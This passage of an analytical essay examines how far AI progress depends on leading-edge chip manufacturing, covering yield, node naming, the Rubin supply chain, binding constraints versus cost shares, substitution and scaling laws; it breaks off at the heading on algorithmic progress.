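# How far AI progress depends on leading-edge chip manufacturing, and which hardware limits matter most

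## The claim and the parts of an AI chip

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that neural networks require, many thousands of them at once. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train their models on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, and use still more to answer users' requests. This calculating capacity is usually called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or in equivalents of a reference chip, often Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, and the capacity they add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

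Nvidia, the largest of these designers, owns no chip factories, and neither do most of its rivals. They send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's accelerators, mostly in Taiwan and on its newer production lines. This has led to a widespread claim that progress at the frontier of AI depends mainly on mass-producing logic chips, which do the calculations, at the most advanced manufacturing nodes. A node is a generation of chipmaking technology, such as 7 nm or 3 nm.

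### How its defenders put the claim

An early full statement of the claim is *AI Chips*, which Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote in April 2020 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Khan and Mann noted that training a leading AI system could already take a month of computing and cost $100 million. General-purpose processors (CPUs) are impractical for this work because accelerators do it tens to thousands of times more efficiently. Old accelerators are impractical too. Their transistors, the tiny switches in a chip's circuits, are larger and slower and use more power, and the electricity bill alone soon makes them at least ten times as expensive to use as new ones. They concluded that it is "virtually impossible" to develop and deploy cutting-edge AI without state-of-the-art chips. Since the United States and a few allies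 controlled the production of these chips, Khan and Mann saw an opportunity for export controls.

A companion brief, CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, estimates both advantages. A chip from a state-of-the-art node is at least 10 times as cost-effective over three years as a similar chip from an old node, and a design specialised for AI brings a further factor of 10 to 1,000 in training. The brief multiplies the two to get a combined factor of 100 to 10,000. Only the factor of 10 comes from the manufacturing node. The rest comes from chip design, and a designer could in principle get much of it at an older node.

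Recent versions of the claim differ on what is scarce. In its November 2026 overview, Epoch AI traces the pace of AI, and the question of who leads, to one physical input, a type of chip "fabricated at the leading edge by a handful of companies". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued against selling chips or the tools for making them to China in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". His phrase covers every kind of chip, including memory. The narrowest version comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) names TSMC's capacity for 3 nm logic as one of the biggest constraints on AI, and possibly the biggest. This is close to the pure form of the claim, though the article also calls memory the next constraint.

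### Wafer, die and yield

Chip factories, or fabs, work on wafers, which are discs of silicon that measure 300 mm across at the advanced nodes. Machines print the same pattern many times across the wafer, layer by layer, and a saw then cuts it into rectangles called dies. Logic dies do calculations, and memory dies store data. Fabs state their capacity in wafers per month because the work of processing a wafer depends little on how many dies it holds.

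A large accelerator die covers about 600 square millimetres, and some 90 of that size fit on a wafer once the incomplete ones at the round edge drop out. Not all of them work. Yield is the share that do, and it falls as dies grow, because a larger die is more likely to catch a flaw. In the simplest model the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D the average number of flaws per unit of area. Suppose one flaw for every 10 square centimetres. A die of 6 square centimetres then has a yield of about 55%, and one of half that size about 74%. This is one reason why designers split a big processor into several dies. (They also rescue many flawed dies by switching off the damaged part.)

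A higher yield lowers the cost of each working die. CSET's *Analysts Believe That a Single TSMC 5nm Wafer Costs $17,000* gives modelled 2020 prices of $16,988 for a 5 nm wafer and $9,346 for a 7 nm one. If all 90 large dies on the 5 nm wafer worked, the wafer price per working die would be about $190; if only 50 worked, it would be about $340. Yield also affects how many accelerators a fab can support, which is the number of wafers times the dies per wafer times the yield, divided by the number of logic dies in one accelerator. A fab can therefore produce more working dies from the same number of wafers by raising its yield.

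### Why "3 nm" is a label

The number in a node's name used to match both the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next (Moore, *The Node Is Nonsense*, *IEEE Spectrum*, 2020). Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which roughly halved the transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and let about twice as many fit on the die.

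The two measurements began to diverge in the mid-1990s. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates; by 2011 Intel's 22 nm node had 26 nm gates and a wire half-pitch of 40 nm. At the 5 nm node, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires 36 nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who leads an industry effort to find a better measure, told Moore that the node number had by 2011 "absolutely no meaning". The names still shrink by the old rule. TSMC's next major node after 2 nm is A14, which suggests 1.4 nm, or 0.7 times 2. Under the old rule density would double, but TSMC expects a gain of close to 20%, along with somewhat faster or more power-efficient transistors. A node name therefore shows a chip's place in the sequence, but judging the improvement requires measurements of density, speed and power.

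Sources also disagree on which nodes are "advanced". CSET's 2020 brief defined state-of-the-art as 16 nm and below, the four newest generations at the time. About 8.5% of the world's chip-factory capacity could produce them. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, defined advanced technology as 7 nm and below in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts only TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm families, because the accelerators it tracked through 2024 and 2025 used those. By late 2026 the newest nodes in volume production are 3 nm and 2 nm, and unqualified "leading edge" means these two.

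How much of TSMC's revenue counts as advanced depends heavily on where the line is drawn. In the second quarter of 2026, 2 nm made up 3% of its wafer revenue, 3 nm 30%, 5 nm 33% and 7 nm 11%. The advanced share is 77% by TSMC's own definition, 63% for the nodes in Epoch AI's data (3 nm and 5 nm) and 33% for the leading edge of late 2026 (2 nm and 3 nm). Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that most new data centres received in 2025, is made on a 5 nm-family process, so it counts as advanced by TSMC's and Epoch AI's definitions but is already a generation behind the leading edge.

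### One accelerator from wafer to data centre

Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, began shipping in volume in the second half of 2026. It passes through several companies before reaching a data centre, starting with TSMC.

TSMC makes Rubin's logic dies on 3 nm wafers. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. According to NVIDIA (2026), the finished chip has two compute dies and a total of 336 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion in Blackwell.

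High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory dies placed next to the logic die so that data can reach it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Each Rubin has eight stacks of the newest type, HBM4, which together hold 288 GB, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

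Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into one component. TSMC's method is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The logic dies and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that holds wiring and does no calculating. Ordinary packaging cannot fit in enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia also buys packaging capacity from Amkor and SPIL. The interposer sits on the substrate, a small layered board that spreads the very fine contacts out to a spacing that an ordinary circuit board can accept. Substrate makers include Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. In a November 2026 press release, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level, with the full addition due only in the third quarter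 of 2028, nearly two years later.

The package goes onto a board with a host processor, a CPU that prepares data and schedules the work. Rubin systems have one of Nvidia's Vera CPUs for every two accelerators. Foxconn, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, is one of the firms that build Nvidia's hardware at this stage.

Boards go into racks. The standard Rubin rack, the NVL72, is about the size of a large refrigerator and holds 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. The links that carry data between accelerators are called interconnect. Inside the rack, the interconnect is NVLink, Nvidia's own system of links and switches, which lets all 72 accelerators exchange data fast enough to work on one model almost as a single machine. A separate, slower network connects the racks. Nvidia also supplies this network, which has ConnectX-9 interface cards at each end and Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches in between.

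The speed at which these parts move data can change after a chip is announced. Nvidia first said that each Rubin would read its memory at up to 22 TB per second and exchange data with its neighbours at 3.6 TB per second. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives the final figures as 19.2 and 3 TB per second. The rated number of operations per second stayed the same, but a program that spends its time waiting for data will run more slowly on the chip Nvidia shipped than it would have on the one first announced.

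박 reports that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month by December 2026. If all of them are NVL72s, that is more than 72,000 accelerators, 144,000 compute dies and 576,000 HBM stacks a month. The racks also use leading-edge silicon that accelerator counts leave out, because the Vera CPU and the NVLink switch are 3 nm chips too, as Chiam and colleagues point out.

Which parts belong to the "chip" is again a matter of definition. Epoch AI counts the logic dies, HBM, packaging, substrate, board and final assembly, but not the switches, host CPUs, cooling, power supply or building. A count of chips can therefore include accelerators that add no usable compute because there is no electricity to run them.

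### The argument in four premises

None of the defenders sets the argument out formally, but their statements fit together as follows.

1. **The compute premise.** Progress at the frontier of AI comes mainly from using more compute.
2. **The node premise.** Frontier amounts of compute require accelerators whose logic dies come from leading-edge nodes; older nodes cannot provide them at a bearable cost.
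3. **The scarcity premise.** Of all the inputs to that compute, advanced logic is the scarcest, so it sets the total.
4. **The supply premise.** Manufacturers cannot expand the supply of advanced logic quickly, and AI companies cannot replace it with something else.

*Conclusion:* progress at the frontier of AI depends mainly on how many advanced logic chips the fabs can mass-produce.

Khan and Mann argue for the compute and node premises, and Chiam and colleagues come closest to arguing for the scarcity premise. The best source for the supply premise is probably TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, who told investors in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new node, build the capacity and reach volume production. TSMC sells the wafers, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

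The premise that AI progress depends on compute would be weaker if newer models did much better than older ones trained with the same amount of compute, because better algorithms or data would then explain part of the progress. It would also be weaker if developers used far more compute and got little improvement. Training compute can also grow without new chips, because developers can run the ones they already have for longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from larger numbers of chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs.

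The most direct evidence against the node premise would be a frontier model trained on accelerators from an older node, at a cost that other developers would accept. China is the obvious place to look, because export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC and its Ascend accelerators come from a separate manufacturing chain. A finding that most of the improvement from one accelerator to the next comes from design, number formats or memory, and that smaller transistors add little, would be less direct evidence.

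The scarcity premise concerns the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output if everything else stayed the same. Suppose TSMC delivered a thousand extra 3 nm wafers tomorrow. If the dies then waited in storage for HBM, packaging or a data centre with power, advanced logic would not be the binding constraint. Outsiders seldom see such stockpiles, so they have to judge from prices, sold-out order books and buyers' advance deposits. Informed observers have reached different conclusions. Epoch AI considered HBM perhaps the tightest constraint of late 2025. In March 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh introduced an interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, by naming three bottlenecks: logic, memory and power (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*).

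A fast increase in supply from any source would count against the supply premise, and new fabs are only the slowest source. TSMC can convert tools from one node to another, and Wei said on the same July call that it was already converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. It can also move wafers from phone makers to accelerator designers. Samsung and Intel could win orders that now go to TSMC. A shortage of either eighteen months or six years would make the premise true for a while, but only the longer one would tie the course of AI to the output of a few fabs.

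## What it means to depend on an input

The statement that AI depends on advanced chips can mean any of five things: that nobody can build an accelerator without them, that a shortage of them currently limits output, that they make up much of the cost, that very few firms can supply them, or that AI hardware improves because they do. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

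### Five meanings of "depends"

An input is *necessary* if output falls to zero without it, however plentiful everything else is. The circuit board under an accelerator is necessary in this sense. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the board, the power components and other small parts together cost roughly $250 to $800 per accelerator, compared with about $3,480 for all the components of an Nvidia H200. Nvidia buys boards from several firms, and a better board adds little to the chip's speed. But Patel, of SemiAnalysis, says TSMC checked that Nvidia's board makers could keep up before it gave Nvidia more wafers. If they couldn't have, a shortage of boards would have limited how many accelerators Nvidia could make.

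A *binding constraint* is an input whose increase alone would raise output. For TSMC's 3 nm production in 2026, that input is cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that house chipmaking machines. TSMC must finish more halls before it can install more machines, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two years. Cleanroom space is the binding constraint even though the machines cost far more than the halls, contractors in many countries can build the halls, and more space does not make transistors faster.

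An input's *share of cost* is the fraction of total spending that goes on it. HBM was the largest item in 2024, at $12.1 billion of the $22 billion that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's chip programmes spent on components. Epoch AI nevertheless judges that it was "not yet fully binding" that year, because the four used only about two-thirds of the world's supply. (HBM is not a perfectly clean example, because its makers are few and faster memory does make a faster accelerator.)

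A *chokepoint* is a step that so few suppliers control that losing one would stop or sharply cut output. The standard example is ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin data centre costs about $50 billion and needs the output of three and a half EUV machines, which cost $1.2 billion, a little over 2% of that. The machines' true share of the cost is even smaller, because they keep working for years afterwards. Patel does not expect them to become the binding constraint before 2028 or 2029.

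A *source of performance gains* is whatever makes each new accelerator better than the last. Often it is not something that can run short. Nvidia's B300 does more low-precision arithmetic per second than the earlier B200, although TSMC makes both on the same 5 nm-family process. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia removed some of the circuits that handle high-precision numbers and used the space for circuits that handle four-bit numbers. No supplier controls this design change, and the B200 worked without it.

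An input that is the binding constraint, makes up most of the cost or comes from very few suppliers is nearly always necessary too, so knowing only that an input is necessary tells us little. The four premises behind the claim about advanced logic rely on different meanings of "depend". The compute premise concerns the gains from more compute, the node premise whether leading-edge nodes are necessary, the scarcity premise which input is the binding constraint, and the supply premise how long it will remain so. None of the four requires logic to be a large share of cost. A chokepoint matters mainly to someone who fears an interruption in supply or wants to cause one.

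### Fixed proportions

The simplest model of a binding constraint assumes that every accelerator needs the same recipe. If one accelerator takes *a* units of logic, *b* of memory and *c* of packaging, then

output = min(logic / a, memory / b, packaging / c).

Each fraction is the number of accelerators that one input would allow if the other two were unlimited, and output is the smallest of the three. The formula doesn't include prices, so a cheap input can limit output as much as an expensive one.

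A hypothetical accelerator needs two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot. In one month, its maker can get 200,000 working dies, 640,000 stacks and 90,000 slots.

| Change | Logic allows | Memory allows | Packaging allows | Accelerators made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| 20% more dies | 120,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| 10% more stacks | 100,000 | 88,000 | 90,000 | 88,000 |
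| 25% more stacks | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Six stacks per accelerator, supply unchanged | 100,000 | 106,667 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

Another 40,000 dies go into storage without raising output. Increasing memory by 25% raises output by only 12.5%, because packaging then limits output to 90,000. In the last row, the designer accepts less memory on each accelerator, which also raises output by 12.5% without a new factory.

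The amount of each input a chip needs therefore matters as much as the supply of that input. Epoch AI notes that real accelerators can use very different amounts of memory, packaging and logic, so a count of chips is not enough to tell which input limits production. Nvidia's B200 has 192 GB of HBM and its B300 has 288 GB, so a given supply of memory is enough for a third fewer B300s than B200s.

Yield also affects how much of each input a working chip requires. Besides the yield of logic dies, Epoch AI includes packaging yield, the share of packages that work, in its formulas for logic, HBM and packaging. It does so because a failed package wastes its dies and memory stacks. If packaging yield rises from 90% to 95%, output rises by about 5.6%, whichever of the three inputs limits production.

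### Moving phone wafers to AI

A real estimate shows how much the formula matters. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues estimated how many more AI chips could be made if weak phone sales freed some of TSMC's 3 nm wafers. They estimated that smartphone makers would use 437,000 of those wafers that year. Moving 5% of them to AI would yield about 0.1 million more Rubins, or 0.3 million more of Google's TPU v7 accelerators. Moving 25% would yield about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

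Five per cent of 437,000 wafers is 21,850, and 25% is 109,250. The TPU figures work out at 13.7 accelerators per wafer in both cases. The Rubin figures work out at 4.6 per wafer in the 5% case (0.1 million Rubins) but 6.4 in the 25% case (0.7 million). The number of Rubins per wafer does not depend on how many wafers are moved, so the difference must come from rounding. At 6.4 per wafer, the 5% case gives 0.14 million, 40% more than the published figure.

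A calculation from power use gives a similar number. Patel says a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. A rack of 72 Rubins draws between 190 and 230 kW, according to the trade site Hashrate Index, so a gigawatt would power 313,000 to 379,000 Rubins, or 5.7 to 6.9 per wafer. But Patel and the wafer estimate both draw on SemiAnalysis, so the agreement shows only that the firm's figures are consistent with each other.

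An estimate based on die size gives a higher figure. A Rubin compute die covers roughly 800 square millimetres, so about 64 fit on a wafer. That is enough for 32 Rubins if every die works and 16 if half do. A yield of half is the bottom of the range that Epoch AI considers typical at advanced nodes. Some of the gap probably comes from the CPUs, switches and network chips in a Rubin system, which also use 3 nm wafers, and poor early yields may account for more. The 0.14 million is best taken as a low estimate of what the logic would allow.

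A wafer that a phone maker gives up supplies only logic, because phones use neither HBM nor CoWoS. At eight stacks each, 0.14 million Rubins need about 1.1 million stacks of HBM4. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply HBM demand of around 35 billion gigabits in 2026, so the extra Rubins would take about 1% of it, and the 0.7 million Rubins in the larger case would take between 4% and 5%. These shares are small, but Epoch AI describes all three HBM makers as effectively sold out. If they can supply nothing more, the gain in accelerators is zero. If they can supply half of what the new dies need, the gain is 0.07 million rather than 0.14 million.

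The slump in phones would also free some memory. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in consumer device sales would release about 11 billion gigabits of ordinary memory. HBM4 takes nearly four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same capacity could make about 2.8 billion gigabits of HBM4, enough for 1.2 million Rubins. That would more than cover even the larger case, but memory makers had probably already planned for a fall of 10% to 15%. Ordinary memory had also become about as profitable as HBM, so they had little reason to convert lines unless accelerator designers paid more.

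Packaging is less of an obstacle. TSMC sizes its CoWoS lines to the number of 3 nm wafers it expects, so it would have little spare capacity for an unexpected batch. But designers can send work to Amkor or ASE, or use EMIB, Intel's rival packaging method, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt. The estimate of 0.1 million Rubins therefore holds only if HBM makers and packagers can both find capacity for them.

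### Buying all of an input, or hardly any

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers bought over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic, and infers that memory and packaging were the main bottlenecks. That may well be right, but a large share of purchases doesn't show that an input is scarce. AI data centres buy every NVLink switch that Nvidia makes because nobody else has a use for one, and they would do so even in a glut. In the hypothetical month above, the accelerator maker could own the entire packaging industry and still have 10,000 slots idle while it waited for memory. Scarcity can also differ between types of the same input. Epoch AI notes that stocks of the simpler type of CoWoS built up in mid-2025 while the type that Blackwell needs stayed tight.

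AI can also be limited by an input when it uses only a small share of the supply, because what matters is whether it can get more. Apple took most of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025, and AI was a minor customer. Yet when Google realised late that year that it needed many more TPUs, TSMC replied, in Patel's account, that it was sold out and could find perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. More wafers would have meant more accelerators, but phone and PC makers had already ordered them.

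Epoch AI calls advanced logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025 because AI companies could outbid other buyers for it, whereas more HBM or CoWoS required new capacity. That argument assumes that TSMC sells to the highest bidder. Patel says TSMC has held its prices down and has preferred to allocate wafers to customers' CPUs over the same customers' accelerators, because it regards CPUs as a steadier business. Chiam and colleagues report that AI customers get clear priority over consumer electronics. Both accounts could be right if that priority takes effect over a year or so, as contracts run out and phone makers move to 2 nm, and does little for a buyer who needs wafers next quarter. While AI's share of wafers is small, AI companies have many other buyers' wafers to bid for. Fewer remain as AI's share grows, and Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take 86% of 3 nm output in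 2027.

### Substitution over months and years

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. Economists measure how far buyers can depart from them by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero the recipe is rigid. A standard formula that allows for any value is

Y = [α^(1/σ) · G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

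where Y is output, G the scarce input, X everything else and α the weight of G, roughly its share of cost. As σ approaches zero, this becomes the min formula with two inputs.

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) applied it to the German economy after Russia cut off its gas. Gas was about 1% of national spending. If σ is exactly zero, losing 20% of the gas reduces output by 20%. At σ = 0.05, still a very rigid economy, the loss is 2.7%, and at σ = 1 it is 0.2%. Gas use fell by about a fifth, and the economy shrank by 0.4% in the worst quarter and then stagnated, but it avoided the ruin that industrialists had predicted.

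A little substitution greatly reduces the loss in the gas example because gas is such a small part of the total. Logic dies make up about 13% of component spending, according to Epoch AI, and a 20% cut in their supply would reduce accelerator output by 11% at σ = 0.05, a value taken from the gas example that may not hold for chips. The same cut in HBM, at 63% of spending, would reduce output by 18%, close to the 20% loss with no substitution. If output means working data centres, the loss from a 20% cut in logic falls to about 4.5%, because the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin cost around $1.1 billion at $20,000 each, about 2% of the total. Anyone who argues that logic is or is not replaceable should therefore specify which output they mean. A company with too few accelerators can spend more on memory, networks and power to keep the ones it has busy, but that does not help Nvidia make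 more of them.

Time matters at least as much as the formula. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2015), Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar studied the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. The subsidiaries' output fell roughly one-for-one with their imports from Japan over the following months, as the min formula predicts. German firms had longer to adjust, and one glassmaker switched its furnaces from gas to fuel oil. Moll and colleagues also stress that an economy is more flexible than any single process, because buyers can change products or suppliers even where engineers cannot change the inputs.

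Designers of AI chips also have more ways around a shortage the more time they have. Within a quarter they can change almost nothing. Nvidia, for example, designed the Rubin package for eight HBM stacks, so a seven-stack version would be a new product. Over several months designers can ship more of an older chip, move packaging to another firm or take over a phone maker's wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell, which needs no 3 nm logic for its compute dies, to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. Over two or three years designers can change the mix of inputs their chips need, and TSMC can build a new fab, which Patel says takes that long. An input can therefore strictly limit production in one quarter and limit it only loosely three years later. Patel doubts that such adaptation will spare AI companies a chip shortage, because one of the easiest substitutions, taking capacity from phones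 and PCs, works only until there is little left to take. Demand may also grow faster than designers can adapt.

### Prices, queues and prepayments

A rising price is the most obvious sign of scarcity to outsiders. Memory makers have been raising their prices steeply, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues reported that rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips, by then almost two generations old, were still going up. Rising rents are evidence that compute is scarce, but they don't identify which component is in short supply. Flat prices are harder to interpret. Patel says that TSMC has not raised its prices to match demand, and that ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their capability improved. So the prices of two of the most important suppliers in the chain are almost no help in judging scarcity. The price of HBM also lags behind changes in supply and demand because it is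 sold on long contracts.

Economists sometimes judge dependence on an input by its share of total spending, because the share climbs when supply shrinks and buyers cannot switch. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, points out that spending on oil rose from 2% of world output in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. He concludes that an input's cost share is a good guide to its importance only for small disturbances, and that the change in the share is the better guide for large ones. By that test HBM looks scarce, since Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% to 63% of component spending between early 2024 and late 2025. But part of that rise came from designers putting more memory on each accelerator, which they might have done even if HBM were plentiful.

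Queues are the natural sign of a shortage when prices do not move. SK Hynix and Micron sold out their HBM for 2025, and SemiAnalysis found that all the small cloud companies it asked for a cluster had already committed their capacity. But a product that sells below its market price will have a queue at almost any level of supply, and buyers who expect rationing order more than they need. A shortage may also affect some buyers more than others. Nvidia booked wafers well before Google did, so in late 2025 Google faced a shortage that Nvidia had largely avoided.

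Money paid in advance is harder to fake. Customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and even to buy its EUV machines, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia has signed orders that it cannot cancel. These commitments show what buyers expect to be scarce, which may differ from what is scarce now. Buyers can also pay in advance to shut out rivals, in which case one firm's deposit creates the shortage that the next firm sees. A supplier that can pay for its own factories may never ask for deposits, so their absence proves little.

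Company accounts may not show which inputs are going unused, even though unused stock should appear in inventory. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of unfinished goods in January 2026, but it does not publish how much of that was bare logic dies and how much was chips already in packaging. To estimate the split, Epoch AI had to assume that 70% had reached the packaging stage.

A jump in the supply of a single input is the closest thing to an experiment. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. If packaging had still been the only limit, the four big designers would have used all of the increase, but Epoch AI estimates that their share of capacity fell from 99% to 83% between the first and second quarters of 2025. Epoch AI drew a straight line between year-end capacity figures, so the date of the drop is less certain than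 the drop itself.

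## How much of AI progress comes from more compute

Each new frontier model differs from the last in compute, training data and design, and companies publish few of the details. To separate the effect of compute, researchers either train many small models under controlled conditions or estimate what companies used to train the large ones. The small-model experiments came first and are still the clearest evidence that more compute improves models.

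### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Some sources report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the loss itself.

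Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. When the developer picks the best model size for each budget, the curve is roughly

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C is training compute and C₀ a constant. The exponent is small, so doubling the compute cuts the loss by only 3.4%, and ten times the compute cuts it by 11%.

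Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and revised the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Theirs has a term for the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and another for the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 in the loss formula is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the formula, and splits each tenfold increase in compute equally between parameters and tokens.

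| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and removes about 29% of the loss that remains above the floor.

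The same formula shows how a better training recipe can substitute for more chips. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. It used nearly as much compute as Chinchilla, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it. If Gopher had kept its original ratio of parameters to tokens, it would have needed about four times as much compute to match Chinchilla.

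Diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main evaluation dataset. A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. A scaling law can predict how much compute a lower loss will require, but nobody has a formula for what a model with that loss will be able to do.

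### Compute after pretraining

Developers now spend much of their compute on other things. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The model has to write out every attempt, so RL uses a lot of compute. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, pretraining loss does not depend on RL. (He is now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

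The gains from RL can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. This progress also took more compute. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, it said it had increased training compute for its reasoning models tenfold and still saw clear gains.

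Using more compute for inference, which means running a trained model, can also improve results, because reasoning models tend to answer better when they write more working first. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. But developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed. WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

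Most inference compute goes to customers, whose demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it (Sevilla, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). An accelerator serving customers is not available for research, although the revenue helps pay for more accelerators. Counting operations alone understates how fast inference capacity is growing. An index that also includes memory and the links between chips grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw compute (Li, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Epoch AI, 2026).

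Experiments also use a large share of compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research money went to trial runs and other experiments rather than the final training of released models. A lab with a fixed stock of chips can therefore train a much larger model by running fewer experiments, at the risk of using worse training methods.

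### How fast compute is growing

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026.

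The stock of installed chips has grown faster than sales. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson, 2026) estimates that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, and the summary *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The stock has outpaced sales because it still reflects the 2023 burst in sales. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year and owners keep old chips running, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate.

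The computing performance of the largest AI supercomputers has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The number of chips in a leading machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so they contributed equally. Both depend on manufacturing, but adding more chips doesn't require better ones.

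Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the compute in the largest training runs has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, though few figures exist for closed models after early 2025. By the estimate in the first section, a third of that growth came from longer runs, which let training compute grow faster than the hardware. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that share implies runs get about 1.6 times longer each year, so a three-month run would become a thirteen-month one in three years. Few developers would wait that long for a model, so this source of growth should run out well before 2030.

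### What better algorithms contribute

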